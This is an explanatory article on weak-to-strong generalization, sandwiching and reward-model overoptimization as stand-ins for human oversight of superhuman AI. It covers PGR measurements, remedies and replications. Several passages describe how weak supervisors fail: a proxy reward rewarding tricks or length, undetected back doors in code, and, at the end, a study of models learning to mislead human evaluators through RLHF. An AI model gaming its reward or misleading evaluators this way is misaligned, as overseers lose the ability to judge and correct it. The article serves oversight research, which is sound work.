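# Capability gaps between current models as analogues for overseeing superhuman AI

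## What problem do these experiments stand in for?

In capability-gap experiments, a weaker party supervises a stronger AI model while the researcher, who holds the correct answers, measures how well the supervision works. The weaker party may be a small language model or a person who lacks training in the subject. These experiments are analogues for a target situation that nobody can set up in a laboratory today, in which people oversee an AI that surpasses them in every area. Nearly all of the work concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and it began with a proposal made in 2021.

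### How a language model learns, and from whom

Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous body of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings to improve its predictions. The text already contains the right continuation, so nobody has to grade the predictions. To predict well, the network must learn grammar, facts, programming conventions and much else. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions.

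Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the output the model should give. For instance, the input might be a film review with the label "positive", or a request with a good reply that a person wrote. The model shifts towards all the labels, including any wrong ones, because the training procedure has no way to identify them.

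Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written answer with a comparison. The assistant model produces two or more replies to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and turns two scores into a probability that the person prefers reply 2 to reply 1:

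P(reply 2 preferred) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either; if one scores a unit higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. In the last step, the assistant writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. No person looks at most of these replies. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, but someone still has to know what counts as passing.

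Everything after pretraining depends on a supervisor who can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when the supervisor cannot, using the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Nobody can write the example answer for fine-tuning. In RLHF, a rater comparing two such programs will pick the one that looks better, the reward model will learn what looks better to raters, and reinforcement learning will produce more of it. Automatic tests catch a crash, but they miss a hidden back door that no tester thought to look for. The resulting model would not necessarily behave badly, but nobody knows how training on the cases people can judge would carry over to the cases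 they cannot.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

The direct experiment would be to take an AI that surpasses people at everything, have people train it, and check the outcome. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) pointed out that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities, and no system yet meets the definition used here. Even if one did, people could not check the outcome on the tasks that matter most, because they would not have the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also argue that even one failure to align a superintelligent system could be catastrophic, which makes trial and error on the real system a bad way to learn. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its announcement of that paper, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem itself could not be studied directly and offered an analogy instead.

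Researchers have built three kinds of analogue. In each, the experimenter creates a gap and hides the ground truth from the supervisor.

In one experiment, a small, weak language model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a large, strong model fine-tunes on those labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) says the small model "acts as a human producing data" and the large one represents the superhuman model.

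In a sandwiching experiment, the researcher chooses a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts, who are in the weaker position, then try to get reliable work out of the model. Bowman and colleagues also bar the non-experts from using any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts examine the result only after the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded. The researcher repeats the cycle with better methods of oversight, hoping to find one that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, without an expert checking the result.

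The remaining kind of experiment studies judgement and may involve no training. A weak judge, either a small model or a person without access to some key information, decides whether to accept a stronger model's answers. The judge often uses a scalable oversight method, a technique that lets a supervisor assess work it could not assess unaided. In debate, for example, two copies of the strong model argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. These experiments measure how often the judge is right.

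### From sandwiched people to small models

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the general approach in 2021. Her main example was getting health advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. GPT-3 had been trained on far more text about symptoms and remedies than any member of an internet forum had read, yet a plain request for advice tended to produce what a random forum member might have posted. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some reference group of people at a particular task. She suggested that researchers practise on such models because the difficulty of getting good advice from GPT-3 resembled, on a small scale, the difficulty she expected with superhuman AI.

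Cotra proposed sandwiching for tasks such as summarizing, translating or advising, where no automatic signal is good enough to train a model to its full strength. Go has such a signal, because a computer can determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than any person without relying on human judgment. A sandwiching experiment might test whether people who cannot program could train a coding model to the standard that software engineers would have achieved, or whether people who know only English could do the same for French translation.

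Experiments of this sort are slow. In a 2022 post, Samuel Bowman, who was then setting some up, estimated that a participant could spend tens of minutes on a single question and that a full study usually took weeks, after repeated pilots. Colleagues kept asking him whether a weaker language model could play the non-expert. He concluded that it could for some experiments, and that these would take a few hours. For example, he suggested having a small model judge a debate between two larger ones.

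Bowman also saw that the substitution might remove oversight from the exercise. If the two models differ only in ability, the small one can easily win by asking the large one for the answer and believing it. He thought researchers might have to create a conflict artificially, for instance by instructing the strong model to argue for a wrong answer, and he was unsure how much they could learn without one. Later that year, he ran the human version with colleagues at Anthropic.

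In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI took the substitution further by removing the conversation between the two parties, so that the weak model influenced the strong one only through its labels. This rules out the ask-and-believe strategy, because the student's answers never reach the supervisor. The experiment is also cheap to run, because it requires no hired participants, only two models of unequal ability and a task with known answers. Burns and colleagues found that the strong student outperformed its supervisor in almost every setting they tried, though by very different margins. They called this effect weak-to-strong generalization.

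### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

Burns and colleagues observe that, with unlimited data, a student model that simply fits a weak supervisor's labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. If those labels were the student's only source of knowledge about the task, better labels would be the only way to correct the mistakes, and nobody could supply them for superhuman AI.

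The hope is that pretraining on a huge body of text has already given the strong model the knowledge it needs to do the task well, so the supervisor only has to indicate which task it is. Suppose a weak supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets four in ten wrong. Those labels would be poor material for teaching a model how reviewers express praise and complaint. But if the model can already tell the two apart, the labels may be enough to show that this is the distinction wanted, and the model can then draw it more accurately than the supervisor did. Getting a model to use knowledge it already has is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching it something new. Burns and colleagues make the same argument about code. A model that can write a complicated program should, intuitively, also be able to tell whether the program follows the user's instructions.

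The word "intuitively" matters there because a model can absorb sound medicine and folk remedies from the same internet and store both as things people write, without any internal marker for which are true. Labels from a non-expert could not then elicit that knowledge, and someone would have to supply it. Whether a given model has such a marker is an empirical question, for which Bowman and colleagues offer a working test. They count a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of high-quality data, makes it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it does badly when simply asked, meaning only that it does worse by default than it can, not that it has bad intent.

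### Measuring how much of the gap closes

The training experiment of Burns and colleagues turns this idea into a number. They split a dataset in half and proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the first half with the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the second half become the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student.
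3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers mark against ground truth. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 84%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.8. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels gets 1. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still presents the same steps and formula as the usual procedure.

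A PGR of 0.8 may be less impressive than it sounds. The student in the example is still 6 points below an accuracy the same model can demonstrably reach, making 16 errors per hundred questions where the ceiling model makes 10. If the ceiling had been 70%, the same PGR would have left only 2 points unrecovered. PGR alone does not show how reliable the student is, or whether its remaining errors fall on trivial questions or important ones.

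The ceiling is also only an estimate. Burns and colleagues intend it to represent everything the strong model knows about the task, but it is the score that one training method produced. Fine-tuning on correct labels might teach the model something new, which would set the ceiling too high. The ceiling can also be too low. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), where models act step by step in simulated environments, a student trained on a weak model's attempts beat the model intended as the ceiling on one set of tasks. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses the same formula, but its ceiling is a strong model trained by reinforcement learning, so its figures measure a different gap from the 2023 ones.

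Small gaps cause trouble of a more arithmetical kind, because the gap is the denominator. With the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 90%, one extra point for the student adds about 0.03 to the PGR. With the supervisor at 88%, the same point adds 0.5, and on a test of a thousand questions a score near 90% has a standard error of about one point. A result of that sort could be 0, 1 or anything between by luck. Published tables show the effects:

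- *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves some PGR entries blank, because the weak model had outscored the strong ceiling and the fraction lost its meaning.
- The research group EleutherAI, repeating the experiment with openly available models, set aside 4 of its 25 datasets. Supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them, and there was no gap to recover.
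- *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compares PGR across several weak models and finds no meaningful pattern in the differences.

Researchers can avoid the worst of this problem by choosing their models carefully. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project that uses performance gap recovered (PGR) to grade AI agents' research, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a pair of models partly because the gap between them was substantial.

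Whichever models are used, these experiments need correct labels to train the ceiling model and to calculate all three scores. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted the correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard. People overseeing a superhuman AI would not have such labels, so they could not compute a PGR for it and would have to trust a method that had scored well on analogues. EleutherAI concludes that even a model that generalizes as intended needs checking against something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

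One method tries to predict the student's performance without labels, using the internal representations of the two models. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests such a predictor on molecular and language tasks, in one case with 28 small models supervising the same large one, and reports a strong correlation with the students' actual performance. The researchers needed labels to establish that correlation, so anyone who used the predictor on a superhuman model would be assuming that it still holds where nobody can check.

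## How well can a small model train a larger one?

In Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments, how well a small model could train a larger one depended heavily on the task. On many language tasks, large models trained on a small model's labels closed at least half the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, they closed about a tenth of it. The second result is more worrying because developers use predicted preferences to train real assistants.

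### Three tasks, one procedure

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size. Their pretraining compute varies by a factor of ten million. The researchers use "GPT-2-level" to describe a supervisor's approximate ability, and the series does not include the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

Every experiment followed the three steps set out above, but the tasks differed in what a label was.

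For language classification, the researchers converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for example, became several items, each pairing the question with one option, which the model classified as correct or incorrect. Correct and incorrect items were about equally common, so guessing would score about 50%. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, such as 0.7 for "correct", so they included the supervisor's confidence as well as its answer.

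The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model read the moves of a game up to some position and wrote the next move, which counted as correct only if it was the best one. The researchers trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more. Here each label was only the move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability, without the probability itself.

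For reward modelling, the data were comparisons OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. The supervisor estimated the probability that a person had preferred one reply to another, and the student learned to match that estimate. Burns and colleagues scored the student on how often it picked the reply the person had preferred. They did not use the student to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

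With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, the results were as follows (a PGR of 50% is the same as 0.5):

| Task | Student's output | PGR | As the student grows, PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification (median of 22 datasets) | Yes or no | Above 20% even for the widest gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | A move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
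| ChatGPT reward modelling | A score for each reply | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Stays roughly flat |

Students that beat their supervisors sometimes did so by only a small margin. Accuracies on the reward-modelling task all fell between roughly 60% and 72%, so a tenth of the gap was at most about one percentage point.

Training by much weaker supervisors also left some students worse at chess puzzles than they had been before. The pretraining data included many chess games, so a large model could solve some puzzles with no further training. PGR doesn't capture this failure, because these students still outperformed their supervisors and so counted as successes.

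### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student can get worse even as it learns to match its labels more closely. Machine-learning practitioners usually associate this with training for many epochs, or full passes through the training data. After several epochs, a model may start to memorise individual examples and do worse on new ones. Practitioners usually guard against this by training for fewer epochs.

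A student trained on weak labels can overfit to its supervisor's errors without seeing any example twice. If the supervisor tends to rate long answers as correct, for example, that tendency runs through the whole dataset and the student can learn it. Burns and colleagues tracked students' accuracy against the true labels during a single epoch of training on reward modelling. Accuracy generally rose throughout the epoch when the gap between the two models was small, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and began to fall well before the end. Plausibly, the student first identifies the task and later learns the supervisor's particular errors.

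*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which trains reward models from hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of two models, still limits every run to one epoch as a safeguard. This prevents repeated exposure to the same examples, but the 2023 curves show that the supervisor's errors can harm training before the first epoch ends.

Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when the student's true accuracy peaked, rather than training to the end, added around 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. They called this cheating, because finding the peak requires checking the student's answers against the ground truth throughout training, and the experiment assumes that the supervisor has no ground truth. An overseer who did have reliable labels for a few thousand examples could train the student on them instead. Picking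 the best of many noisy measurements also makes the result look slightly better than it is.

An overseer could legitimately hold back some weak labels and stop training when the student agrees with them most closely. Burns and colleagues did this for the language tasks, as did EleutherAI in its replication. But agreement can keep rising after the student has started to get worse, because a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes also agrees more with the held-back labels. On the language tasks, stopping this way left PGR about 10 points lower than stopping by ground truth. An overseer couldn't legitimately stop by ground truth, but doing so in experiments is still a useful diagnosis because it measures how much performance the student loses by imitating the supervisor's mistakes.

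*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), which studies mathematical problems, reports that filtering out a weak supervisor's incorrect labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. This would make sense if the supervisor is mostly right about easy problems, because removing its errors would then remove mostly hard problems.

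### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

Burns and colleagues' main remedy for the language tasks changes what the student is trained towards. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the label. If *f* is the probability the student gives to "yes" and *q* is the target, this is

CE(f, q) = −[q log f + (1 − q) log(1 − f)]

and it is smallest when *f* equals *q*. Plain weak-to-strong training uses the supervisor's probability, *w*, as the target. The auxiliary confidence loss adds another target, the student's own current answer rounded to a firm yes or no:

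L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂), where f̂ = 1 if f > t, and 0 otherwise

The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts, and *t* is the threshold above which that prediction is treated as a yes. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the two terms are equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α)·w + α·f̂. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's 0.8 is treated as 1, so with an α of 0.75 the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student still predicts that the answer is correct.

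Training a model on its own predictions risks reinforcing its confident errors. Burns and colleagues started α, the weight on the student's own predictions, at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had most of the influence at the beginning. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In the paper's terms, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5-level performance. The loss also reduced the harm from overfitting. At large gaps between supervisor and student, using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points for students trained without the confidence loss, but by only about 5 points for students trained with it.

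The loss helped only when the gap between supervisor and student was large. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it, perhaps because their own predictions were not much better than the supervisor's. It also had little effect or lowered performance on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

The method also depends on knowing how often the right answer is yes. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as a yes, which suited datasets they had balanced themselves. This made little difference for most pairs of models but a significant difference in a few settings, and related confidence losses gave negative results on highly unbalanced data. Anyone checking an AI's code for hidden back doors would have unbalanced data and would not know the true proportion of yes answers. The balancing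 step is also practical only when there are few possible answers, so it is impractical for chess, where the model has to write out a move. The best remedy the researchers found for chess was to train through a series of intermediate models.

Replications have found weaker support for the confidence loss. EleutherAI used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and a student with 8 billion. The loss did better than plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at comparable model sizes, so this does not contradict the 2023 result.

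The results are less favourable for reward models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tried the loss on six public preference datasets with two pairs of models. When tested on the dataset it had trained on, the student improved in six of the twelve combinations and got worse in the other six.

### Showing the student the material first

Burns and colleagues tried to improve reward modelling, which had the lowest scores, without changing the weak labels. They reasoned that a supervisor can more easily direct the student to a concept that is already prominent in the student's internal representations. Earlier research had found that a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent sentiment prominently, even though it was given no labels showing which reviews were positive.

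The researchers therefore added a step, called generative fine-tuning, before training the student on the weak supervisor's preference labels. They took the ChatGPT comparison data, removed the record of which reply people had preferred, and trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad.

The step also improves a model trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too, to keep the comparison fair. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the illegitimate early stopping brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, comparable with the plain results for language and chess. An overseer could not use that early stopping in practice, and without it most of the gap would remain.

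Some of the gain may also come from help that a real overseer would not have. People or stronger models had written some of the replies the student read, and the weak supervisor could not have produced work of that quality. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only. They tested generative fine-tuning only on reward modelling, so it is unclear whether it would help on other tasks.

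### Why the tasks came out differently

Burns and colleagues list the contrast between the language tasks and reward modelling as an unanswered question. There are several possible explanations, but none accounts for all three tasks.

One possible explanation is the number of answers to choose from. With two options, a supervisor that is right 60% of the time gives a usable signal, because its scattered errors partly cancel out. A chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, and a very weak supervisor may get most puzzles wrong without its wrong answers revealing the right one. This could help explain why the smallest chess supervisors taught their students almost nothing, but it cannot explain why reward modelling, which also has two options, had the worst results.

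Later experiments also suggest that open-ended answers are not a barrier in themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, students that performed sequences of actions in simulated environments consistently outperformed their supervisors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports a PGR of 100% or more for some models on mathematical problems, though with an improved two-stage method.

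Familiarity from pretraining is a more likely explanation for the success on language tasks. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly included simple science questions like those in these datasets. On many of the tasks, giving the largest models five worked examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct labels, so the ability was already easy to elicit. Pretraining text also contains many opinions about good writing, but it is much less likely to include the preference judgements of the particular people OpenAI hired. Generative fine-tuning helped on this task, which is consistent with the student lacking a ready concept of those judgements.

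Chess complicates this account because the models had seen plenty of it. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 (a strong amateur standard) or higher, in the same notation as the puzzles. But those games record the moves people made, which aren't necessarily the best moves that the puzzles require. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) finds that language models play decently in positions similar to those they probably saw in training, but become unreliable as positions grow less similar. If the same was true of the 2023 models, correct labels for 50,000 puzzles may have taught the ceiling model some chess as well as eliciting what it already knew. A weak supervisor could not have matched the gain from that teaching by elicitation alone, so the PGR would be low.

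People disagree about which of two replies is better, so noisy labels are a natural explanation for the reward-modelling results. Some of that noise, however, has no effect on PGR. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the test labels are wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is *a* will then appear to score

a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The same formula applies to the supervisor, student and ceiling scores, so subtracting one score from another cancels the *e* at the front. The factor (1 − 2e) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR and also cancels. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, true scores of 60%, 84% and 90% become 56%, 70.4% and 74%, and PGR is 80% for both sets of scores. Random noise in the test shrinks the gap and makes the estimate less precise, but it does not push PGR down to 10%.

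Noise could still harm training, since both the supervisor and the ceiling model learn from human preferences. Systematic disagreement seems a more serious problem than random error. OpenAI's data mixed several datasets, which may differ in what counts as the better reply, and results from Le and colleagues give some reason to think they do. Their plainly trained students averaged about 1 point below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and about 6 points below it on other datasets of the same general kind. Weak supervision accounted for only 1.15 points of the larger shortfall, and the rest remained with correct labels. A student may be able to apply several versions of "better", and a weak supervisor's labels have to indicate which one is wanted.

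Burns and colleagues also trained differently on each type of task. On the language tasks, they trained for two epochs and used the weak labels to decide when to stop early. They trained for five epochs on chess and one on reward modelling, without early stopping. These choices may explain some of the contrast in the table, though the effect on reward modelling is probably limited, since even ideal stopping added only about 5 points.

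### Does the ordering hold on open models?

The basic effect has held up well in replications. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that had a gap to measure. The ranking of the tasks is harder to check because each replication covers only one or two of the three tasks and uses models much closer in size than OpenAI's.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of language and chess. It uses two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3, with the smallest model in each as the supervisor. The paper is mainly about a method for filtering labels, but it also reports results for students trained on unfiltered labels. The language task consists of multiple-choice questions about science and social situations, and the chess task again uses Lichess puzzles.

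They do not report PGR. Their measure, Recovery, starts from the student's score before any training instead of from the supervisor's score:

Recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

Their published accuracies allow both to be calculated for the unfiltered students:

| Student | PGR, questions | PGR, chess | Recovery, questions | Recovery, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
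| OLMo2 7B | 85.3% | 34.8% | 48.3% | 69.9% |
| OLMo2 13B | 82.9% | 37.7% | 12.2% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96.4% | 94.4% | 86.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.5% | 68.4% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 89.0% | 82.3% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.1% | 94.5% | 86.8% | 95.5% |

PGR is higher for language than for chess with all six students, as it was in 2023, although the difference ranges from 2 points to about 50. But Recovery is higher for chess with five of the six.

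This happened with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student. Its supervisor answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. The student scored 73.8% before it saw any labels, 74.7% after training on the weak labels, and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was 83%, but nearly all of that came from what it could do before training. The weak labels added only 0.9 of the 7.4 points that correct labels added. On chess, Recovery is higher than PGR because the untrained models scored zero in this set-up. The 7-billion-parameter student could have reached a Recovery of 54% just by matching its supervisor.

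So the supervision may contribute little to a high PGR on a language task. This may also apply to the 2023 results, at least for the largest students, which could already do many of the language tasks from a short prompt. The comparison is not exact, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not fine-tune the supervisor for the language questions, and a lower supervisor score raises the PGR.

The decline in performance gap recovered (PGR) that OpenAI saw on chess puzzles as students grew does not reappear. Among the Qwen3 students, PGR dips at 4 billion parameters and then recovers, even though their supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. However, the largest of these students has only about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, and OpenAI saw the steepest declines at far wider gaps.

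The evidence on reward modelling is mixed. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) trained reward models from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia.

In tests on GPT-2 models, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* found that accuracy rose with the size of both supervisor and student. To improve the student, it also replaced the standard loss with variants that measure the distance between the student's and the supervisor's probabilities in the reverse direction. With these, the student equalled or beat its supervisor in 10 of 12 settings and fell short in the other two.

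Le and colleagues' plainly trained students did much better than OpenAI's on some datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student beat its 1-billion-parameter supervisor on all six datasets, with PGRs between 32% and 146%. Taken at face value, this result would move reward modelling out of last place. But with Qwen3 models, the student did worse than its supervisor on three of the six datasets, and PGR ranged from −89% to about 1,000%.

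These figures come from very small gaps between supervisor and ceiling. Dividing each student's gain by its PGR gives a gap of at most about 5 points, and in one case less than a tenth of a point. The developer of the Llama models had also already tuned them to follow instructions, whereas OpenAI started from base models. That tuning may have made the difference between good and bad replies more prominent in the student, which was also the aim of generative fine-tuning.

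The open-model results therefore support the ranking of language and chess by PGR, but they don't settle where reward modelling ranks. Settling that would require testing all three tasks on a single family of models, with a gap in preference accuracy wide enough to measure.

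## What happens when the weak supervisor's judgement becomes a reward?

A reward model can predict people's preferences well on a fixed test and still work poorly for training an assistant. Burns and colleagues did not run the reinforcement learning step, so they left open whether a student reward model with a high PGR would work well there. They also left open how well their methods would work under optimization pressure, meaning training that pushes hard for higher scores.

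### Why optimization is harder than fitting labels

When a student is fine-tuned on a supervisor's labels, the researcher chooses the examples, and a mistake the supervisor makes on one example in a thousand affects one label in a thousand. In reinforcement learning, the student generates the outputs the supervisor judges, so outputs the supervisor overrates can become common even if they were rare at first.

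Best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of optimization, shows the effect without any training. The model writes n replies, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a trick that earns a bad answer the top score. In a test on random pairs of replies, only about one pair in 500 includes the trick, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But among 1,000 replies to a single request, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the reward model will then pick a bad answer. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because each round of training makes the trick more common.

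### How far can training push an imperfect reward?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect on models of the GPT-3 generation, a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know how far training can push a reward before true quality falls, a problem called overoptimization. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The researchers then optimized an assistant against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used. The proxy is the weak supervisor here, and the gold model supplies the ground truth.

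They measured the amount of optimization by how far the assistant had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the optimized model and π₀ the original, this is the average, over replies that π writes, of

log [π(reply) / π₀(reply)]

It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 replies gives a divergence of about 5.9. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, and setting the original model's average gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed these curves:

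Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization improves true quality, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, it peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 replies, and choosing among more replies makes the result worse. The researchers chose this formula using data up to 1,000 replies, then found that it predicted the results well up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fits less well near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

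Larger proxies had a smaller β, so an assistant could gain more from them before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Weak evidence suggested that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their sizes. If so, the accuracies that Burns and colleagues measured carry some information about the step they left out.

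Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the assistant. When optimized against a proxy with only 12 million parameters, an assistant with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score. But the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the proxy overstated their quality by nearly the same amount, so a wider gap between student and supervisor did not make overoptimization worse. This is encouraging for oversight, but the experiment compared only two sizes of assistant, and neither could deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

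### Why true quality falls

Random error in the proxy would not produce a peak. Suppose the proxy score is true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. True quality rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls.

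Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the assistant producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length no longer improves them.

A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the assistant drifts from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early, and it did not raise the gold score available at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues calculated that fresh labels should do more. If researchers retrain the proxy so that the same distance *d* is covered in *k* rounds, the final gold score should be higher by β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay constant between rounds. The calculation also assumes that the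 gold model judges new outputs as well as old ones. People overseeing a superhuman AI might judge each new batch less reliably than the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality in a simplified model where the quality of replies is normally distributed:

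gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality between replies, *K* is the divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may lower quality.

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score reached by best-of-n sampling grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was close (an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 without label noise), but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Returns diminish steeply under both formulas. Under the square-root formula, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000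 raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

The trend also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But a weak supervisor's errors tend to be systematic. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, more comparisons will teach the proxy that preference more precisely. Aouad and colleagues also only selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model, and left training a model against the proxy to future work.

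### Do people fall for the optimized answers?

A gold reward model can show that true quality has fallen, but not whether a person would notice. If people could easily spot the bad outputs, they could reject them and correct the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice. Its 45 evaluators judged a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which version had produced them.

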